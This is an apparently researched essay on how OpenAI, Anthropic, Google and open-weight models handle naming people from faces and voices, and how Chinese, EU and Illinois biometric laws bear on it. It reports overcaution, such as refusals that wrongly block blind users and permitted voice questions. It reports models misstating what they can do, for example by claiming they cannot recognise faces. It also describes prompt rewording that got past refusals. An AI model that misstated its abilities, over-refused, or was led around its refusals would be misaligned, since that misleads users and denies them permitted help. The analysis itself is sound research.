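Article 11 of the draft covered sensitive traits. According to Global Times' *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology*, it would have barred anyone from using face recognition to analyse such traits without the person's consent. It made exceptions for national security, public safety and emergencies. Mendoza (2023), in *China wants to limit facial recognition use, with exceptions*, observed that the draft left security uses by the state unrestricted. The rule would therefore have constrained shops and app developers much more than the police.

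Commentators have described the revision in general terms. Trivium China's *CAC finalizes releases facial recognition regulations* (2025) calls the final rules slightly looser. Baker McKenzie says the regulator wanted to avoid excessive restraints and balance security with innovation. Gong and Luo think the government wanted to regulate the technology without stifling it, and mention that it removed "several detail-oriented provisions". Neither law firm's article discusses the removal of Article 11, which set an important limit on inferring people's religion from their faces.

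The new definitions may partly explain this. The draft did not define facial recognition technology, while the final text defines it as technology that uses facial information to distinguish an individual's identity. Software that guesses a shopper's ethnicity without identifying her does not fit this definition, so a rule about it would have been out of place. Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation closed on draft Information Security Technology Face Recognition Data Security Requirements* describes a precedent, a 2021 draft standard that distinguished face verification, face recognition and face analysis, and applied only to the first two.

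The privacy law still protects people against some of these inferences. It lists religious belief and health as sensitive information, so a company generally needs separate consent to record an identifiable customer's apparent religion. It does not name race or ethnicity. The list is open-ended, and a regulator could argue that it covers them because misusing such information can easily harm someone's dignity, but Article 11 would have made that argument unnecessary.

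### The exemption for training

Article 2 exempts the use of facial recognition technology in China for "research and development or algorithm training purposes" from the measures. CSET calls this a loophole that apparently permits unrestricted use for training AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued guidelines clarifying regulations on safe application of facial recognition* reports that the CAC deliberately left room for research and development.

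The exemption may be narrower than CSET's translation suggests. The Chinese original, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人脸识别技术应用安全管理办法* (2025), refers to "人脸识别技术研发、算法训练活动", literally "facial recognition technology research and development, algorithm training activities". "Facial recognition technology" could describe both activities, in which case the exemption would cover training a face recogniser but not a general-purpose model.

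Suppose a developer in Hangzhou collects 500 million captioned pictures. If it only trains a model on them, it is probably not using facial recognition technology as the Measures define it, so it doesn't need the exemption. But if it first runs a face recogniser over the collection to find and delete pictures of people who have objected, it is using facial recognition technology. On the narrow reading, the Measures would apply to that use because the developer is training a general-purpose model. This would be an odd result, since the Measures would make it harder for a developer to remove faces than to leave them in.

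Even on the broad reading, the exemption only removes the duties in the Measures. Baker McKenzie finds the position unclear but tends to believe that the privacy law's general requirements still apply. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, has no doubt that they do, and adds that the full duties apply once a company puts the technology into real use. The blog's firmer view that the privacy law still applies is more convincing, because the exemption is worded to limit only the Measures and the privacy law is an act of the national legislature. CSET's word "unrestricted" therefore goes too far. A developer training on portraits still has to get separate consent or show that it is reasonably processing lawfully disclosed information.

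### When a chatbot names someone

A user in Shanghai might upload a photograph of a woman and ask a chatbot for her name. The Measures do not mention chatbots, and the guides by Baker McKenzie and by Gong and Luo do not discuss them. The law firm Hunton (2025) says the Measures cover the use of facial recognition technology to process facial information "to identify an individual". Whether the chatbot does this depends largely on how one reads the definitions in Article 19.

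The Measures arguably apply to a chatbot that recognises an actress by her features alone. They define facial recognition technology by its function, without requiring a database, and the chatbot uses facial information to distinguish her identity. The term that would seem to exclude it, the identification of a specific individual, does not appear in Article 2, which sets the scope. Article 19 defines that term as a comparison with stored faces, as the AI Act does, but the term matters only for Article 11, which encourages the use of official databases.

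The developer could reply that the Measures as a whole are written for systems that store faces. They require organisations to keep facial information in a device and to count the people whose faces they hold, and nobody can easily count the people a general-purpose model has learned to recognise. Baker McKenzie's typical examples are a visitor entrance system and a police camera that compares faces with a list of fugitives. The developer could also deny that the model used the woman's face, since it might have identified her from a name badge or a famous film set.

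The wording favours applying the Measures when the face is the only clue, but a regulator might hesitate because the consequences would be drastic. The chatbot company would have to notify the woman and, unless it had another legal basis, obtain her separate consent. If the photograph itself counted as facial information, sending it to the company's server would also conflict with the rule on local storage. The company could not realistically meet these duties for strangers, so the only practical way to comply would be to stop the model from identifying them.

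As under the GDPR, a trained refusal would therefore be more useful to a developer than it is in Illinois. If the model only describes the woman's coat, nobody is using her face to establish her identity, so the Measures probably do not apply. They probably do not apply if it guesses her religion either, although the privacy law might then require her consent.

The privacy law also gives developers a reason to treat famous people differently from private individuals. An actress's name and publicity photographs are lawfully public, so a company can fairly argue that it may connect the two. Naming a private person to a stranger could affect her significantly, and Article 27 would then require her consent even if her picture was already online. A model that named only celebrities would largely fit this distinction, but neither the privacy law nor the Measures expressly requires developers to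 build one.

The measures would much more clearly cover an assistant that remembers its user's friends by their faces. Matching new pictures against stored templates is the one-to-many comparison that Article 19 describes. The developer would normally need separate consent from every friend to keep those templates on its servers. It would also have to file with the regulator after storing the faces of 100,000 people, a threshold it would reach with only 10,000 users if each had ten different friends.

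## OpenAI's refusals to identify people by face and voice

In March 2023, OpenAI gave a small group of users early access to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It released the model widely in September. Between those dates, its staff measured how well the model could recognise people and trained it to decline requests to identify them.

### Three kinds of refusal

OpenAI sampled prompts from an early trial with more than a thousand testers. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of a picture, including questions such as "who is this?"

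OpenAI tested recognition on public datasets of celebrities and members of Congress, and used photographs of employees to represent private and semi-private people. In one task, the model was given a reference picture of someone and had to find the same person in other pictures. In another, it had to name a prominent celebrity or politician from a single photograph. Matching pictures does not depend on what the model learned in training, as naming does, so a user who already has a labelled picture of a stranger can use it to identify her in other pictures.

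OpenAI then trained the model to refuse requests about identity, requests about sensitive traits such as age and race, and requests for ungrounded inferences. The model should not say who is in a picture or whether two pictures show the same person, even if the user only wants to know whether both show her own grandmother. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that neither the picture nor the user's text supports. OpenAI's examples are answers to the questions "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?"

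Outside testers had found that early versions of the model readily drew such conclusions. When they made it choose between options and explain its choice, the explanations often contained stereotypes. When a tester asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her weight and body positivity. OpenAI collected prompts like these from the testers, had people review them, and trained the model to answer them with a one-line apology. One training example pairs a photograph with a question about the person's personality type.

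OpenAI gave a more cautious explanation for refusing to state sensitive traits. It cited research on face analysis systems that work better for some races than others, but added that equal accuracy would not remove the problem, because a system that recognises everyone's race equally well can still harm some groups more than others, depending on who uses it and why.

### What a 98 per cent refusal rate measures

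In OpenAI's internal tests, the trained model refused more than 98 per cent of identification requests, and its accuracy at identifying people fell to 0 per cent. It refused every request for an ungrounded inference.

A refusal rate is the share of a chosen set of risky prompts that the model refuses to answer. The accuracy tests were multiple-choice with five options, so random guessing would score about 20 per cent. A score of zero therefore shows that the model was declining to choose, not that it was unable to recognise anyone. OpenAI wrote that it could "steer" accuracy to zero, which implies that accuracy had been higher before. A plaintiff in a case like *Delgado* might cite these tests as evidence that the model can recognise people.

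The perfect score for ungrounded inferences is less impressive than it looks, because half the refusals were still longer than OpenAI wanted. The company also checked the style of the refusals, counting only short ones as correct, and training raised the share of short refusals from 7.5 to 50 per cent. OpenAI did not describe what the long ones contained, but one that explained at length why the woman's clothes did not prove she was a nurse would have defeated much of the purpose of refusing.

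OpenAI did not report how many prompts it used, so the 100 per cent score may come from a small sample. It also published no test of how often the model refused harmless requests about pictures of people. A model that refused every request involving a face would have scored 100 per cent on both refusal tests. OpenAI acknowledged that its refusals were "fairly broad but imperfect".

The figures are also weak evidence of how the model responds to determined users. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, for instance by asking which films the man in the picture has appeared in. OpenAI tested whether written instructions inside an image could get round its safety training, but it took them from a general collection of such tricks and did not report separate results for faces.

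### The cost to blind users

Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision, was one of the first organisations to use GPT-4V. Its app had long connected blind people with sighted volunteers who describe what a phone camera shows. In its new tool, Be My AI, the model wrote the description. Nearly 200 testers tried it between March and early August 2023, and 16,000 people were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day by September.

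Testers repeatedly told Be My Eyes that they wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI pointed out that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester said how much it had meant to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

OpenAI's compromise was to let Be My Eyes describe faces and people without naming them. In September 2023 the company was still designing the safeguards for this. It said it hoped "someday" to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do, while dealing with concerns about privacy and bias.

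The compromise gives blind users much of what they asked for. A user can learn that the man at the door is about sixty, has a white beard and is smiling. She still can't learn that he is her uncle, even if he would agree to let the app recognise him. The model refuses regardless of such consent, although the GDPR and the Illinois Act both allow for it.

Be My Eyes also lets users leave the AI session and talk to a human volunteer, who can name a politician they recognise in the picture. Biometric laws would not normally apply, because they concern technical processing of faces and the volunteer is only looking at a picture. A volunteer might therefore give a blind user a name that the model would refuse to provide.

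The refusal may still be justified. The app cannot tell whether a user is blind, and an exception for people who say they are would be easy to abuse. Testers also complained that the model made basic mistakes with great confidence, such as reporting a dish that was not on the menu. A blind user who was given the wrong name for the man at her door could not easily check it.

### How far the law explains the refusals

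The GPT-4V system card mentions law only in passing as a reason for the refusals, and it names no statute. Its discussion of Be My Eyes says that the risks of analysing faces include harmful bias and "privacy considerations and the laws that govern them".

In July 2023, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that OpenAI was worried about what its chatbot would say about people's faces. She wrote that releasing the feature could cause legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need consent to use biometric data. OpenAI's lawyers were probably aware of this risk, because the first Illinois biometric suit against the company, over scraped training pictures, was filed three weeks before her report.

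Comparing the refusals with the law in force at the time gives a better idea of how much the law could have required.

| Refused request | Example | Closest legal rule in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is this? Is it the same person? | The GDPR's ban on processing biometric data to identify someone, with its exceptions |
| Sensitive trait | Race | The GDPR's ban on processing data that reveal racial origin, with its exceptions |
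| Sensitive trait | Age | No special rule |
| Ungrounded inference | Who is more dangerous? What job does she have? | No special rule, unless the guess concerns a protected trait such as religion |

OpenAI's refusals to identify people have the clearest legal counterpart, because under the GDPR they help to show that the company does not process faces to identify anyone. The Be My Eyes compromise follows the same line between describing people and identifying them. Lawyers may have helped to draw that line, but a company that cared only about protecting strangers from stalkers might well have drawn it in the same place.

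The Illinois Act explains the refusals much less, because the model refuses only after it has processed the picture. If OpenAI had mainly feared the Act, it would have had more reason to block pictures of faces altogether or to switch the feature off in Illinois.

Law is a poor explanation for the refusals to make ungrounded inferences, such as guesses about someone's job or how dangerous they look. The GDPR has a general requirement that personal data be accurate, but it does not single out such guesses, and the EU had not yet passed the AI Act. OpenAI's own explanation, that these guesses reinforce stereotypes and are often wrong, is enough to account for the refusals.

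OpenAI also treated several of its choices as open questions, which suggests that it did not think the law had settled them. It asked whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, whether they should infer gender, race or emotions from pictures, and whether blind people should receive special consideration. Turing died in 1954, so the GDPR does not protect him. But a model that made an exception for people like him would have to check every face to find the ones that qualified. A blanket refusal avoids this problem, but it also withholds the names of people whom no privacy law protects.

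### The same rule for voices

A year later OpenAI had to decide what to do about voices. Earlier voice assistants generally converted speech to text before passing it to a language model, which removed the sound of the speaker's voice. GPT-4o processes text, images and sound in a single neural network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It can therefore respond to an accent or tone of voice, and it might also recognise the speaker.

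OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify anyone by voice. It cited the privacy of private individuals and of public figures in obscure recordings, as well as the risk of surveillance. It did not cite the law as a reason for this rule, although the Illinois Act lists voiceprints as identifiers.

The rule has two exceptions, both based on the words spoken rather than the voice. If a caller gives her name at the start of a recording, the model may repeat it. It may also identify famous quotations, so if a random person reads out "four score and seven years ago", it should answer that the words are Abraham Lincoln's. It should still refuse to say who is speaking when a celebrity reads out an ordinary sentence.

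The voice rule is more careful than the one for faces because it distinguishes between evidence a model may use and evidence it may not. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4V refusals did not mention name badges or captions, which are the visual equivalents of a caller giving her name.

The system card reports how often an early version of the model and the released version behaved correctly.

| What the model should do | Early version | Released version |
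|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answer when the words allow it | 70% | 83% |
| Refuse ungrounded inferences and give cautious answers about traits such as accent | 60% | 84% |

The GPT-4V tests had no equivalent of the second row. OpenAI could have raised the first score by making the model refuse more often, but that would have lowered the second. Both rose, so the model had become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

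The released version still refused about one in six requests that it should have answered. That matters if most people who ask such questions have harmless reasons. If 900 of 1,000 requests concerned quotations or names spoken aloud and the other 100 asked the model to recognise a voice, it would wrongly refuse 153 and wrongly answer two. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm those two answers could do. For example, naming an anonymous whistleblower from a recording could harm her far more than a student would be harmed by a refusal to identify a quotation.

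The scores may not apply to real recordings. OpenAI made many of its audio tests by converting written prompts into synthetic speech, and it warned that these might not represent background noise or people talking over each other. It did not specify how it produced the clips for the speaker test. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, also examined the model for risks that included person identification.

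Unlike the GPT-4V card, the section on speakers does not report how often the model could name someone by voice if it tried. The refusal score of 98 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the model can recognise thousands of broadcasters or nobody.

### Copying a voice

OpenAI found during testing that GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's own voice without being asked. The model evidently picks up enough about a speaker during a conversation to reproduce how they sound. This does not prove that it could recognise the same person in a later conversation, but it makes it harder to argue that the model processes only the words.

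OpenAI responded by restricting the model to preset voices that the company had created with voice actors. A separate classifier checks the audio as the model generates it and stops the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 per cent of its alarms in English were false, and about 5 per cent in other languages.

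The classifier is a form of speaker verification, although OpenAI could get the actors' agreement beforehand. The company uses voice matching to control what the model says but trains the model to refuse users' requests for it.

### Accents and other guesses

The 2023 rule treated sensitive traits much like identity, and the model refused most questions about them. For voices, OpenAI distinguished between traits by whether someone could plausibly determine them from the recording. It trained the model to answer questions about accent and nationality with a hedge, for example that the speaker sounds British "based on the audio". The model should refuse to guess traits that OpenAI thought nobody could determine from sound alone, including race, occupation, religious beliefs, political attributes, personality, intelligence, looks, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history.

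This list partly overlaps with the EU's ban on biometric categorisation, which also covers race and religion. The AI Act had entered into force a week before OpenAI published the card, although the ban did not yet apply. But OpenAI's list omits trade union membership and includes intelligence and attractiveness, so unlike Anthropic's usage policy, it does not look copied from the Act.

The EU's AI Act bans certain inferences because of what they are about, while OpenAI's test is whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Perfect accuracy would be no defence under the Act for a system that inferred people's religion from their voices. But OpenAI's definition of an ungrounded inference excludes any that the audio supports, so the company would need another reason to refuse those.

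OpenAI's distinction is hard to apply to nationality. An accent can suggest where someone learned to speak, but not their citizenship. A woman who grew up in Glasgow with Pakistani parents may sound Scottish and be a citizen of Britain, Pakistan or both. A guess at her nationality is not obviously better grounded than a guess at her occupation. The hedge helps a little, because "they sound British" describes the voice without claiming that the person is British.

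Accents can also be a proxy for ethnic origin. A landlord screening callers could ask the model about their accents and get an answer, even though it would refuse a question about their race. But refusing every question about accents would inconvenience language learners, actors and anyone trying to follow a film. OpenAI seems right to have allowed these answers, but the rule prevents less discrimination than its list of forbidden traits suggests.

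The score for this rule rose from 60 to 84 per cent, which leaves errors in about one case in six. OpenAI combined the two kinds of request in a single figure, so the errors could be refusals to describe an accent, guesses about someone's religion, or both. Only the guesses would be of much interest to a European regulator.

### Training data and opt-outs

OpenAI also filtered GPT-4o's training data to reduce the amount of personal information in it. When people had asked OpenAI to leave their images out of training, the company computed a fingerprint of each image (a code that identifies the file) and removed every matching copy from the dataset.

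OpenAI's opt-out is very different from the written release that Illinois requires, because it leaves people to find out about the dataset and object. It also applies only to particular images, so a woman who submits her portrait does not remove the pictures her friends have posted. To find those, OpenAI would have to search the dataset for her face, which would itself require face recognition.

OpenAI also said it relies more on later measures because filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context, so most effective testing and prevention happens after the model's initial training. That is reasonable for harms caused by the model's answers, since a photograph of a senator at a rally is useful training data whether or not the model later names people in it. But it is not a reasonable position on legal duties about collecting data.

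### The Model Spec's privacy rule

The system cards describe how OpenAI trained two models, while the *Model Spec*, its behaviour specification, is supposed to apply to all its models. The company released the first edition in May 2024, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* already listed "Protect people's privacy" among the rules.

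Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the privacy rule among the platform rules of the Model Spec's February 2025 edition, which users and business customers could not change. The rule kept its high rank in the October 2025 edition, where it belongs to the top level, called "root".

OpenAI (2025) writes in its specification that whether information counts as private or sensitive "depends in part on context". For public figures, the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. It should give a user the office telephone number of Toronto's mayor but decline to give her personal number. It should also list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, because they advertise their services. Refusing to list them would violate the specification, as would giving out the mayor's personal number.

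The rule does not mention faces or voices, so applying it to a photograph requires interpretation. Read on its own, it seems to allow the model to name a footballer, which GPT-4V's refusals did not allow. His name is generally public, and sharing it would rarely harm him. However, the rule gives the model good grounds to refuse a man who photographs a stranger on a train and asks for her name, because information can be private even when it is available online. Her name may appear on her employer's website, but she has not told it to him, and he could use it to find out where she works.

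The October 2025 edition has an exception for material that users supply themselves. The model may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and telephone numbers, because the user already has them. By the same reasoning, it could copy names from the captions in a photo album. But the exception covers only what is already in the user's material, and the model should not "create or infer missing parts". Matching an uncaptioned face to a captioned one would infer a missing caption, so the exception probably does not cover it.

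OpenAI wrote that its restrictions on sensitive material have no "good cause" exception, even for seemingly legitimate research. If a stranger's name counts as private information, a blind user who explained why she needed it would get the same answer as anyone else. Her best argument would be that context makes the name less private, for instance that the person in the picture is a relative, but the model cannot check this.

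### What OpenAI's newest models do

OpenAI published a new edition of the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document was reorganised around underlying values to help models use judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The five values include minimising harm and acting with care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

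Privacy seems to have become more prominent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one and found that the explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and violating the law, and less on preventing physical harm. The October 2025 edition mentioned violating the law in that passage, but not privacy. Mowshowitz considers this a bad change, though he thinks most key elements remain.

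The main changes that OpenAI announced do not mention faces or voices. Its summary of the October update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists context, memory, personalisation, oversight and side effects. An earlier update in August covered teenagers and questions that rest on false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The general privacy rule remains the specification's most likely basis for declining to name a stranger.

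A more emphatic rule would not guarantee a refusal. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition. *SpecEval* found significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. For example, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification prohibited this.

The question still matters in practice because OpenAI's current models accept images. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which the company released to developers in November 2026, take text and images and return text. The release notes reproduced by Releasebot describe the models' strengths but don't mention photographs of people.

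The 2023 and 2024 scores come from much older models, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT now responds to a stranger's face. OpenAI called its first refusals conservative and hoped to answer more questions about people where the risk was low. It had moved in that direction by 2024, when it let GPT-4o describe accents. Newer models may therefore answer questions about age or appearance that GPT-4V would have refused, and they may have become better at telling a name on a badge from a name inferred from a face. Testing this would take two sets of pictures, one in which the face is the only clue to who someone is and one in which a caption or badge gives the name. A model that followed the 2024 voice rule would refuse to name the people in the first set but would name those in the second.

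## Claude's face rule and the models that do name people

Since at least July 2024, Anthropic has instructed Claude not to name people in photographs. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-4V to refuse. Google's Gemini and several open-weight models will name a celebrity on request. Google faces the same biometric laws as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the difference between their models is some evidence that those laws alone don't determine whether a model names people.

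### Acting face blind

In August 2024 Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for Claude's website and apps. The first ones, dated 12 July, included a rule about faces (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024).

Anthropic instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to respond "as if it is completely face blind", like a person who can see faces but cannot recognise them. The rule appeared only in the prompt used for conversations with images. If a picture contained a face, the model was not to name anyone in it or imply that it recognised them. It also had to leave out details it could know only by recognising someone, since calling a man a former president, for example, would largely identify him.

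The model could ask the user who the person was and then discuss whoever the user named, but it could never confirm that this was the person in the picture. If a user uploaded a portrait and said it showed his local councillor, Claude could help him write to her or summarise her voting record, but it could not agree that the woman in the portrait was the councillor. Without this restriction, someone with a photograph of a stranger and a staff list of 50 names could identify the stranger by trying each name until Claude confirmed one.

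A later prompt, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, marked the rule "CRITICAL" and explicitly extended it to celebrities, business people and politicians. It listed occupation and notable accomplishments among the details Claude should leave out. Anthropic may have made these changes because the model was still naming famous people, but the prompt does not explain them. Neither version includes a reason for the rule or mentions the law.

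### From the prompt to the model

The face rule is missing from the prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, all released in 2025. It is also missing from the three versions of the Opus 5 prompt, dated July to November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). But Claude's official behaviour has not changed. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for people who send images to Claude, still states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images" and refuses such requests.

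Anthropic has probably moved the rule from the prompt into the model's training. The published prompts never applied to businesses that use Claude through its API, the interface for other companies' software, and Willison wondered in 2024 whether Claude might be better with faces there. A trained refusal also applies to API use. When the blogger Max Woolf tested Claude Sonnet 4 through the API in July 2025, without Anthropic's prompt, it declined to name anyone.

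Anthropic may also use unpublished instructions. According to the Opus 5 prompt, the company can add reminders to a conversation, for instance when a classifier flags something. One is called "image_reminder", but the prompt does not include its text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations. The model recited detailed rules that were not in its published prompt, and he concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished. The lack of a face rule in the published text is therefore only weak evidence that no such rule exists.

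The refusal does not follow from Claude's general instructions. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and naming a president at a campaign rally is unlikely to do that. The vision guide points to the company's usage policy, which forbids customers from tracking people by facial recognition without their consent. But *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads that policy as aimed mainly at police forces and other institutions. The policy does not clearly apply to someone who has forgotten an actor's name.

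### What a name badge permits

A model that acts as if it were face blind can still report the name on a conference speaker's badge, which the user could have read too. When a model names the speaker from her face alone, it supplies the link between her face and her name, which it learned in training and which the picture does not contain.

The 2024 prompt was unclear about badges. Its ban on naming "any humans in the image" would cover the speaker, but it also told Claude to describe the picture as a face-blind person would, and a face-blind person would read the badge. The most sensible interpretation is that Claude could report that the badge reads "Dr Patel" without confirming that the wearer was Dr Patel, since a colleague might have borrowed it. The current guide mentions neither badges nor names supplied by the user, and its flat statement would rule out using either if read literally.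 A name stored in the photograph's metadata makes no difference, because Claude does not receive metadata.

A model can also work out a name from the scene. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took famous photographs and replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one. When asked who was in the picture, Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, still named the missing person in 62.1 per cent of its responses, and the highest rate for any model was 72.7 per cent. Kimi-K3 can recognise faces too, since the researchers used it to check that the well-known people they inserted into other pictures were identifiable from a portrait alone.

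A correct name is therefore poor evidence that a model has used someone's face, which makes it hard to test a rule that allows names from context but not from faces. A model might recognise a senator by her face and then cite the sign on her podium as its reason. A ban on naming anyone is much easier to check, but it also blocks answers that involve no biometric processing.

A rule limited to faces also protects people less than it seems to, because a name worked out from a lanyard and a banner is as useful to a stalker as one recognised from a face. *Contextual Identity Laundering* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 refused to identify public figures by their faces but sometimes worked out who they were from the surroundings. It gave no name when a photograph contained few such clues. The test involved one person and five photographs of public figures, so it cannot show how often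 this happens.

### Six models and four pictures

Woolf published his comparison on his blog, minimaxir. He first uploaded a photograph of Barack Obama to three chatbots. Gemini named Obama, but ChatGPT and Claude did not. Woolf then sent four pictures to six models through their APIs and told each model to identify "every notable person" and return only their names, from left to right.

| Model | Barack Obama | Max Woolf | Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg | *Fantastic Four* film poster |
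|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described the scene | Described him | Declined | Named the film but not the actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | Correct |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | Named the characters |
| Llama 4 Scout | Correct | Nobody notable | Right names, wrong order | Wrong actors |
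| Mistral Small 3.2 | Correct | Declined | Named Sheryl Sandberg instead of Chan | Wrong actors |

The mistakes suggest that some models were guessing from context. Sandberg does not resemble Chan, but she was a senior executive at Meta and appears in many photographs with Zuckerberg. Llama correctly identified the poster as one for a *Fantastic Four* film, but listed three actors from an earlier one, along with the novelist Michael Chabon.

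Gemini's answer on the poster is the most impressive, because the model's training data ended in January 2025 and the poster came out that April. But the studio had announced the cast long before, so the model could have matched the actors to their characters without recognising a face. Woolf tried Gemini on more pictures and roughly estimated that it identified public figures correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

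Claude's answer about the poster was more restrictive than the 2024 rule required. A face-blind film fan could have listed the cast from the title, and Claude turned out to be able to list it too.

Woolf's test was small, and the models he tested are now old. He reported one answer for each picture, which is too few to estimate how often a model names people. His results also don't show what the developers intended. Google, Meta and Mistral may have decided to let their models name public figures, or they may never have trained them to refuse.

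### "Cannot" and "will not"

After ChatGPT declined to name Obama, Woolf asked whether it "can't" or "won't" do so. He reworded his instruction, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 then named the public figures in all three pictures that contained any, though Claude put two of the actors in the wrong order and GPT-4.1 added the film's robot. Both models could evidently name people, whether from their faces or from context, and had been declining to do so.

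Anthropic's vision guide blurs this distinction. It lists identifying people under "Limitations", along with counting small objects and locating things in a picture. Claude does make counting mistakes, but its failure to name people is at least partly deliberate, since the guide itself uses the word "refuses".

The 2024 rule could lead Claude to say something false, because it required Claude to reply like someone who couldn't recognise anybody. Such a person could truthfully say no when asked whether they knew a face, but the same answer from Claude might be untrue. The prompts for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 included a general instruction not to explain refusals, because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". Refusing without explanation avoids giving users a false reason, but they don't learn the real one.

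Models have also given inconsistent accounts of their refusals. In one conversation in *Contextual Identity Laundering*, Opus 4.6 first said it could not recognise any face and later called its refusal a matter of policy. *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that learn about their own users, reproduces GPT-4o's explanation for answering "Unknown" when asked whether a particular person was in a picture, even after seeing a reference photograph. GPT-4o attributed such answers to safety training and to laws such as the EU AI Act. This is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a model's explanation of why its developer trained it in a certain way is unreliable. GPT-4o also claimed that Gemini avoids identifying people, which Woolf's test contradicts.

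There is a reasonable case for "cannot". People often use the word for things they are not allowed to do, as when a bank clerk "can't" disclose a neighbour's balance. "Will not" may invite users to argue. If the model used it only for people it recognised, users could also learn that a stranger was well known. The model probably cannot identify most private individuals anyway.

Users tend to take a chatbot's statements about its abilities literally. Someone who believes that chatbots can't recognise faces may be less careful about uploading pictures of friends. Mistral's model told Woolf that it could not identify people in images, although it had named Obama. A user who discovers that such a statement is false also has reason to doubt the model's other claims about itself, such as whether it can read the files on her computer. Such claims can also create legal problems, because in a case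 like *Delgado*, a developer that had denied in its documentation that its model could identify people would look worse if tests showed that the model could.

The objections are stronger because a truthful wording can keep the main advantage of "cannot". A model could reply "I don't identify people from their faces" to every such question, which is accurate whether or not it recognises the person and reveals nothing about them. Some users would still argue, but the LessWrong post describes its author arguing even when Claude claimed to be unable to help.

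### Newer models

The difference between developers seems to have lasted into 2026, although the evidence is patchy. Opus 4.6 refused most direct requests in the LessWrong test, and Anthropic's guide now covers much newer models.

Gemini still named people in an experiment reported in *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), which examines how well software can hide people in pictures. The researchers obscured an image of Leonardo DiCaprio and asked Gemini to identify the people in it. Gemini named the British politician Nigel Farage and the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. When the researchers repeated the question, Gemini 3 Pro made different guesses. A model that names people can therefore do harm even when it fails to recognise them, for example by attaching an innocent man's name to a picture of a crime.

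### Why the developers differ

The comparison suggests that biometric laws have not in practice forced developers to make their models refuse to name people. It does not prove that doing so is lawful, because a company can break a law for years before anyone sues. Woolf did not report whether the models answered differently in different countries.

One possible explanation is that the companies interpret the law differently. Under the GDPR, a lawyer for Anthropic could argue that a model that answers "who is this?" is processing a face to identify someone, and therefore needs an exception under Article 9. A lawyer for Google could reply that Gemini does not compare faces with stored templates, and that film stars have made their own faces public. Both arguments are plausible. The Illinois Act is a less likely cause, since any scan would happen before the model refuses.

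Meta's record also suggests that exposure to lawsuits does not determine a model's behaviour. Llama named Obama, Chan and Zuckerberg, even though the Tag Suggestions settlement gave Meta more reason than most developers to make its model cautious.

Llama 4 Scout and the Mistral and Qwen models in the test are open-weight. Their developers have less reason to train refusals, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove them. Developers may also have less legal exposure when the model runs on someone else's computer, as the later ruling on Samsung's Gallery app suggests. But these developers cannot close a customer's account, so a trained refusal is one of the few restraints available to them. This explanation does not apply to Gemini, which runs on Google's servers, just as Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents.

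Google might instead have made an exception for public figures. Gemini named the celebrities but not Woolf, as such a rule would require. But Woolf had asked only for notable people, and he doubts that enough labelled pictures of him exist for a model to have learned his face. Gemini may therefore have been following a rule that protects private individuals, or it may simply not have recognised him. If it didn't recognise him, the protection will weaken as models learn to recognise more people. Woolf thinks future models could start to identify people who are not public figures if the technology improves and developers relax their rules, and he asks how notable someone must be before a model may identify them. Anthropic's blanket refusal avoids that question, but it also stops Claude from giving names that almost anyone could supply.

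Woolf's explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasize AI safety more and prefer to err on the side of caution. This fits his results, but a difference in caution could explain almost any difference between two companies. It is also hard to separate from different readings of the law, because a company that thinks the law permits its model to name celebrities would release a model that behaves the same way as one from a company that thinks the law probably forbids it but expects no penalty.

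## Where the laws pull in different directions

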